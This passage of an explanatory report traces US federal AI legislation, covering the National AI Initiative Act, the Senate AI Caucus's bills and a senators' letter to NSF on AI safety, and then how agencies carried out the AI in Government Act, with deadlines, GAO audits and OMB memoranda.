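The total nearly tripled, but the two figures cover different work. The Senate bill specified funding only for NSF's new centers and left its ordinary AI research to the regular budget. Division E set a ceiling for all of NSF's AI research and education, including work the foundation already funded. The Energy Department's share fell by almost a quarter, and Division E dropped the guaranteed center at a weapons laboratory.

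The act authorized billions in federal investments but did not fund them, although Nextgov wrote in *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* that it "funds billions in federal investments". The act's section on research institutes applies "subject to the availability of funds". How much Congress then appropriated for the initiative is hard to say, because spending laws mostly fund NSF and the Energy Department by broad account and leave the agencies to divide up the money.

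The safety language grew considerably. The act told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years, and NIST published one in January 2023. The act also let NIST support research on "safety and robustness", including "verification, validation, security, control", and gave the Energy Department a similar research topic. The act told NSF to report on whether grant applicants should have to submit a statement of ethics or risk. "Control" is the closest the act comes to the worry that Russell and Tallinn raised in 2017, though engineers may use the word to mean little more than keeping a machine stable. All of these provisions concern research or voluntary guidance, so a company that ignored the NIST framework would not violate Division E.

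The forecasting programme was dropped. In its place, the advisory committee was to report on "progress toward artificial general intelligence", a subject in Delaney's bill but not in S. 1558. Its other subjects include rural communities and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, which were also in his bill. Whoever drafted the list probably drew on the FUTURE of AI Act or a later text based on it. As under Delaney's bill, the Commerce Secretary sets up the committee, but it advises the President and the initiative's office instead of the Secretary. It has no seats reserved for labor and civil society, which Delaney's bill had included, though the Secretary must include people from civil society.

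One section of Division E did begin with the caucus's founders, at least as a Senate bill. In 2020 Portman and Heinrich proposed a task force to plan a "national research cloud", a shared pool of computing power and data for academics who could not afford their own. MeriTalk reported the proposal alongside its House counterpart. The enacted task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. It had to deliver a plan covering ownership, security, privacy and cost, but could not buy any computers itself. It delivered its final report in January 2023, and Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act that July to carry out many of its recommendations, according to his office's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*.

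Another part of the defense act required the Department of Homeland Security to report each year on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI.

### Eight bills, or fifteen

In early 2021 Portman told Nextgov that the caucus would now watch over "all eight bills that became law in 2020", but he did not list them. The Senate AI Caucus's undated web page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, gives a total of 15 since 2019 but names only five, all from the end of 2020. Adding three from other records makes a plausible list of eight.

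| Bill | How it became law | Link to the caucus |
|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative Act | NDAA, in modified form | Heinrich, Portman and Schatz wrote it |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force Act | NDAA | Portman and Heinrich sponsored the Senate version |
| Deepfake Report Act | NDAA | Portman calls it his |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | NDAA | Portman and Heinrich claim it |
| AI in Government Act | Year-end spending law | Schatz, Gardner, Portman and Peters sponsored it |
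| Ensuring American Leadership over International Standards Act | NDAA, in part | Portman sponsored it with Catherine Cortez Masto |
| Michael Bennet's proposal on AI standards at the Pentagon | NDAA | Portman backed it as caucus co-chair |
| Bennet's proposal on staff for the Pentagon's AI center | NDAA | As above |

The last three are guesses. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2020) quoted Portman in support of proposals by Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and *Bennet Secures Provisions to Boost American AI Capabilities and Small Business Innovation* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2020) confirmed that the final defense bill included AI measures of his. But Omaar, in *10 AI Legislative Successes Congress Had In 2020*, treats the two proposals as one act, which would leave one place unfilled.

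Gardner's bill for an AI center at NOAA also went into the defense act, as did ideas close to those in a research bill he wrote with Peters and the Commerce Committee's chairman, Roger Wicker. Vote Smart's *Senate Committee Passes Gardner, Peters, Wicker Bill to Advance Artificial Intelligence Research* describes NIST standards, research institutes and an NSF pilot program, all of which have counterparts in Division E. Nextgov counted four caucus measures in the defense act, while the table lists seven.

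A generous count comes close to fifteen. Portman's later record adds two military training laws, in the NDAAs for 2020 and 2022, and the 2022 law on teaching federal purchasing staff about AI. Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA* adds a pilot programme for military data libraries, which brings the total to 12. The explainable AI provision would be the thirteenth, though it only ordered a briefing.

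Authorship is harder to establish. The caucus's page lists the AI Initiative Act as one of its bills that became law, and Heinrich's office has called Division E "a modified version" of it. The House Science Committee traced Division E to H.R. 6216, which has the same title. The committee's Republicans went further in *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Enacted* (2020), saying that Lucas and Johnson had "first introduced" the initiative. That is wrong if it refers to the idea, since S. 1558 is almost ten months older than H.R. 6216 and the GrAITR Act is older still.

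The House committee has the stronger claim to the text. Division E has its title, its own definition of AI and a much larger role for NSF, and it entered the defense bill through a House amendment. The senators' bill may have helped prepare the way, and a Senate aide told Nextgov that the caucus had worked "hand-in-hand" with the House committee for months. House and Senate negotiators had to agree on the final text, and a provision is easier to keep when it has supporters in both chambers and both parties. Building that support was probably the caucus's real contribution to the initiative, though such work is hard to document.

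The national security commission deserves much of the credit for the rest. Portman told a Senate forum in 2023 that the research computing idea had come from the commission (*Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, 2023). Heinrich's office also mentions work on the idea at Stanford. The commission also recommended the training measures in the AI for the Armed Forces Act. The caucus acted as a conduit for these proposals, which was useful because a commission cannot introduce a bill.

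Seven of the eight measures in the table went into the NDAA, a must-pass bill, and the other went into the spending law. The aide called this partly a "symptom of gridlock". Relying on such bills also limited what the caucus could do. Portman noted in 2023 that the laws passed during his time in the Senate promoted research and set rules for the government's own use of AI rather than the private sector's. He did not regret this, and in the same statement he warned against a single regulator for all algorithms.

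### The letter to NSF

In 2021 Heinrich and Portman wrote to NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan. NSF had begun to set up national AI research institutes the year before, and the senators wanted it to add separate themes for safety and ethics, hoping for institutes devoted to each. *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, contains the full letter.

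It defines AI safety as "technical efforts to improve AI systems in order to reduce their dangers". It defines ethics as "quantitative analysis" of matters such as fairness and discrimination, which would exclude most of what ethicists do. The senators knew that NSF already asked its institutes to consider both subjects, but they objected that this approach would make safety only one of the "best practices" in research on something else. They wanted people to study safety for its own sake.

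The letter gives public trust as the main reason, but it also says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". AI alignment researchers describe their problem in much the same words. The House co-chairs said nothing as close to that description in 2017 and 2018. The letter mentions high-risk systems and attacks on AI models, but not the possibility that people might lose control of a system altogether.

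The senators repeated the request that year in a bill, which Senator Martin Heinrich's office announced in *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*. They worded it as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that NSF could have ignored even if the bill had passed.

NSF partly met the request two years later. In May 2023 it announced an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland, which is close to the ethics theme. The same year it opened a grant programme on the safety of machine learning systems, partly funded by the charity Open Philanthropy. That programme fits the senators' definition of safety well, but it pays for separate projects rather than an institute. Whether the letter influenced either decision is unknown.

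### The initiative in 2025 and 2026

Division E does not expire until January 1, 2031, so the initiative's office and advisory committee still have a legal basis. But the act requires "sufficient staff" for the office without giving a number, and an administration could let the office dwindle while the law remains in force.

Members of Congress still use the act as the framework to build on. On June 18, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a current co-chair of the House AI Caucus, introduced a bill that would amend the act to add a center for AI research and evaluation. WTFVote's *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Science Committee.

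The research computing programme has had more visible results. In January 2024, NSF began a pilot that gives researchers computing time and data contributed by agencies and companies. A permanent version needs a firmer legal basis than a task force's report. In the Congress that began in 2025, Heinrich and three other senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act to provide that basis, according to his office's announcement, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. In the House, the *American Leadership in AI Act* has separate sections on the permanent resource and the pilot.

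Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, replaced him as Heinrich's co-chair. The caucus had eight members in early 2021. Its website now lists 17, although two of them, Mitt Romney and Mike Braun, are no longer senators.

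## The AI in Government Act and how agencies carried it out

Cory Gardner, Brian Schatz, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris introduced the first version of the AI in Government Act on September 26, 2018, more than five months before the Senate AI Caucus launched. All of them except Harris became founding members of the caucus.

The bill dealt only with the government's own use of AI. According to Akin Gump's summary, it would have expanded an office in the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and provides shared services for federal agencies, and created an advisory board. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to agencies, was to write a strategy for using AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal jobs, was to define a job category for AI work.

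Schatz introduced a new version, S. 1363, on May 8, 2019, with the other three senators and Gary Peters. In the House, Jerry McNerney, by then co-chair of the House AI Caucus, sponsored H.R. 2575 with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican.

The House passed H.R. 2575 by voice vote on September 14, 2020. According to LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), the Senate placed it on its calendar the next day. The Senate never voted on it separately, but it became law on December 27, 2020, as Title I of Division U of the year-end spending act.

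### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) contains both the May 2019 bill and the version that the Senate Homeland Security committee approved that November. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) is the text that the House passed. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in its entry *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). The enacted text has the same duties and deadlines as the House version.

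| | As introduced, May 2019 | Senate committee, November 2019 | House-passed and enacted, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | 17 members | None | None |
| GSA center expires after | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| GSA's account to Congress | Yearly report | Yearly briefing | None |
| Deadline for OMB's memorandum | None | 270 days | 270 days |
| Who must publish a plan | Every agency | Agencies that use or expect to use AI | Every agency, unless it states in writing that it does neither |
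| Public input | Hearings and online comments on each agency's plan | Comments on OMB's draft | Comments on OMB's draft |
| Single website for all the plans | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy named in the guidance duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for the job category | 180 days | 1 year | 18 months |

Portman and Peters wrote the committee version, which replaced the bill's own definition of AI with the one from the 2018 defense act and set the first deadline for OMB. It also removed most of the outside scrutiny by cutting the advisory board, which would have had eight members from outside government: four from industry, two from universities and two from groups concerned with civil liberties, privacy and civil rights. The committee also cut the GSA center's duty to study the legal and ethical problems of government AI.

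McNerney told the House that agencies' plans "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations", but, oddly, the text it was about to pass mentioned civil liberties and no longer mentioned privacy. The omission may have made little practical difference, since OMB could still cover privacy and other laws protect it.

Official summaries did not reflect these changes. In December 2020 the sponsors announced that the bill was about to become law in a release from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use Of*. It still listed a strategy from OMB and the advisory board, which the committee had dropped 13 months earlier. The list matches Akin Gump's summary of the 2018 bill almost word for word, so the sponsors had probably reused their original description. The Senate committee made a similar mistake in its report,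 which describes an online repository for all the plans, although the committee's version of the bill does not include one.

### The case for the bill

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs made the fullest case for the act in its report, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). Its largest claim, based on a 2017 estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte, was that automating routine tasks could free up to 1.2 billion hours of federal employees' time and save up to $41.1 billion a year. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, used the same figures in the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020).

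These figures are upper limits for automation across the whole government, and a small GSA center and a memorandum would account for little of that automation. They also come from a firm that sells technology advice to federal agencies. The committee took its figures on agencies' plans to invest in AI from Accenture, and Cloud cited a survey by IBM. Both companies sell such services too. The House AI Caucus had also relied on industry for its early briefings.

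The argument about expertise was stronger. The committee noted that no official data existed on the government's AI workforce, but that reports indicated a shortage of experts. Agencies that could not judge what they were buying would need someone to advise them.

The third argument was about rights. The committee acknowledged concerns that AI systems can develop or perpetuate bias and that their decisions cannot always be explained. It cited testimony by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, at the Senate hearing on machine learning in December 2017. Cloud said in the House that President Trump's 2019 executive order had not established accountability for agencies using AI, but that the bill would.

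McNerney connected the bill to the House AI Caucus, saying that as co-chair he had heard how agencies were using AI or hoping to use it. He named seven, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Labor, but did not say who had told him. Still, this was one of the few times a co-chair publicly linked what he had learned in that role to a bill that became law.

Nine organizations endorsed the Senate bill, according to the R Street Institute's *Schatz, Gardner Introduce Legislation To Improve Federal Government's Use Of Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft, Intel and two trade associations, BSA and the Internet Association, represented industry. Four others were think tanks, including R Street, and the ninth was the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for online civil liberties.

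There is no objection to the bill on record. The Senate committee approved it by voice vote as part of a batch, and the three members who spoke in the House all supported it. Voice votes don't record individual positions, so a few members may have opposed it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 2575, AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020) that the bill would cost only around $2 million a year, about half of it for a website and most of the rest for four or five new employees. It also found that the Senate version placed no mandates on the private sector.

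### The duties and their deadlines

The AI Center of Excellence at GSA has to help agencies adopt AI. Its tasks include bringing together people from government, industry and universities, publishing information about agencies' projects, and advising on buying and using the technology. The act has no funding clause for the center and tells GSA to rely as far as practicable on its existing employees and staff borrowed from other agencies.

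The act requires OMB to send every agency a memorandum to guide its policies on buying and using AI, including which officials are responsible. The memorandum must recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security. It must also identify good practice for finding and reducing discrimination and unintended harm, and include a template for the agencies' plans.

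Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following the memorandum. An agency that does not use AI and does not expect to must publish a statement saying so, which lets the public tell it apart from an agency that ignored the law. OMB must update the memorandum at least every two years for ten years, and agencies must publish new plans after each update.

The act requires OPM to identify the skills that AI jobs require and either create an occupational series (a job category) or update an existing one. OPM must also estimate how many AI employees each agency has and forecast how many each will need in two and five years. The act has no penalty for missing a deadline.

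The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated OMB's two due dates in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The other dates follow from the date of enactment.

| Duty | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| OPM's work plan, sent to Congress | April 26, 2021 | December 2021 |
| OMB's draft memorandum | June 25, 2021 | November 2023 |
| OMB's final memorandum | September 23, 2021 | March 2024 |
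| Agencies' plans | March 22, 2022, had OMB been on time | Around September 2024 |
| OPM's list of skills | June 27, 2022 | July 2023 |
| OPM's estimate and forecasts | June 27, 2022 | By May 2024 |
| Job category | June 27, 2022 | Not done by May 2024 |
| First update of the memorandum | Two years after the original | April 2025 |

GSA does not appear in the table because its center already existed when the act passed. GAO counted that duty as fully implemented.

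### Why the guidance was late

Stanford researchers published the first systematic check in December 2022, and a later conference version appeared as *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). They listed 45 separate requirements in the act and two of Trump's executive orders, one from February 2019 and one from December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each requirement, and could verify fewer than 40 percent of them.

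That figure covers the act and the two orders together. It is a minimum, because the Stanford team could find only what was public. For instance, OPM had sent Congress its work plan in December 2021, but the team had not found it.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. Vague instructions don't explain OMB's delay well, since the act names the official responsible and sets a deadline in days. Staffing may have mattered more, as the act gave OMB no money for the work. The timing was also awkward, because a new administration took office 24 days after the act became law.

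By November 2023 OMB still had not issued the memorandum. It told GAO that it was working on the act's requirements but gave no completion date. GAO found that the delay had also kept agencies from writing their plans for following the memorandum's guidance. Meanwhile, 20 of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's review had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, at least 228 of them in operation.

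A new executive order then prompted OMB to act. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023, and OMB opened a draft memorandum for public comment on November 2. OMB must have started writing the draft before the order came out, but GAO described it as a response to the order. The act's own deadline for a draft had passed more than two years earlier.

A second GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that agencies worked faster when requirements came from the president rather than Congress. By June 2024 they had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements that GAO selected from Biden's order. The comparison is rough, because GAO chose which requirements to check. But OMB, OPM and GSA all had duties under both the order and the act, so a general lack of capacity cannot fully explain the slower work under the act.

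### The memoranda of 2024 and 2025

OMB (2024) reported 208 written submissions in its summary of the public comments. Some commenters objected to the exemption for AI used in national security systems. They thought the definition of such systems was too broad and worried that agencies could use it to avoid the rules.

OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, about two and a half years late. Agencies had 180 days to respond. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* reported that agencies across the government had posted plans for updating their policies, listing their uses of AI and deciding whether a use affected people's rights or safety.

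GAO noted in its May 2024 update that OMB had met most of the requirement but had not given agencies the template for their plans. OMB seems to have supplied one later, since Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) used an OMB template in its analysis. That follow-up study covered the plans, the officials in charge of AI and agencies' budget requests.

In April 2025, the second Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, a memorandum whose title begins *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The replacement came almost a year before the act required an update. It was still current policy in August 2026, when OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* cited it.

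The AI in Government Act directs OMB to remove barriers to AI and to protect civil liberties but does not rank these goals, so a president can shift the emphasis considerably. Unlike an executive order, which a president can revoke, OMB's duty to keep issuing guidance and the agencies' duty to publish plans last until Congress repeals them or their ten-year term ends.

### The job category

OPM explained its delay more fully. Its officials told GAO that a single job category would not suit agencies' needs because AI work is spread across many occupations. They also said competing legislative priorities had delayed the decision until the last quarter of fiscal year 2023, but OPM missed that date too.

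In February 2024, *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reported that OPM would issue guidance covering several kinds of job instead of one new category. Hinton (2024) issued the guidance on April 29 in a memorandum to agencies' personnel chiefs, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*.

OPM had a reasonable point, because a category for "AI specialists" would miss statisticians and benefits examiners whose work now involves AI. McNerney had promised the House a new category, but the act also let OPM update an existing one, and OPM had done neither by May 2024. GAO still counted that part as unmet, although it accepted that OPM had by then produced the estimate and the forecasts.

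### The center and its expiry date

The Senate committee's report states that GSA created its AI center in October 2019 "in response to this legislation", but GSA officials told GAO that the agency set up the center with OMB and the government's chief information officer before any law required it. A White House summit on government AI in September 2019 had also recommended such centers. The bill had been public for a year by then and may have contributed, but the committee offered no evidence beyond the order of events.

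GAO confirmed that the center had held government-wide events, hosted working groups and published a monthly newsletter. A related network for federal employees who work with AI had about 1,200 members from 60 agencies in October 2023. None of this shows whether agencies bought or used AI any better as a result.

The section of the act that created the center expired on December 27, 2025. The duties of OMB, the agencies and OPM are in other sections and did not expire with it. It is unclear whether the center survived, as there is no public record of Congress extending the section or of GSA closing the center. GSA had run the center for more than a year without a law authorizing it, and could presumably do so again.
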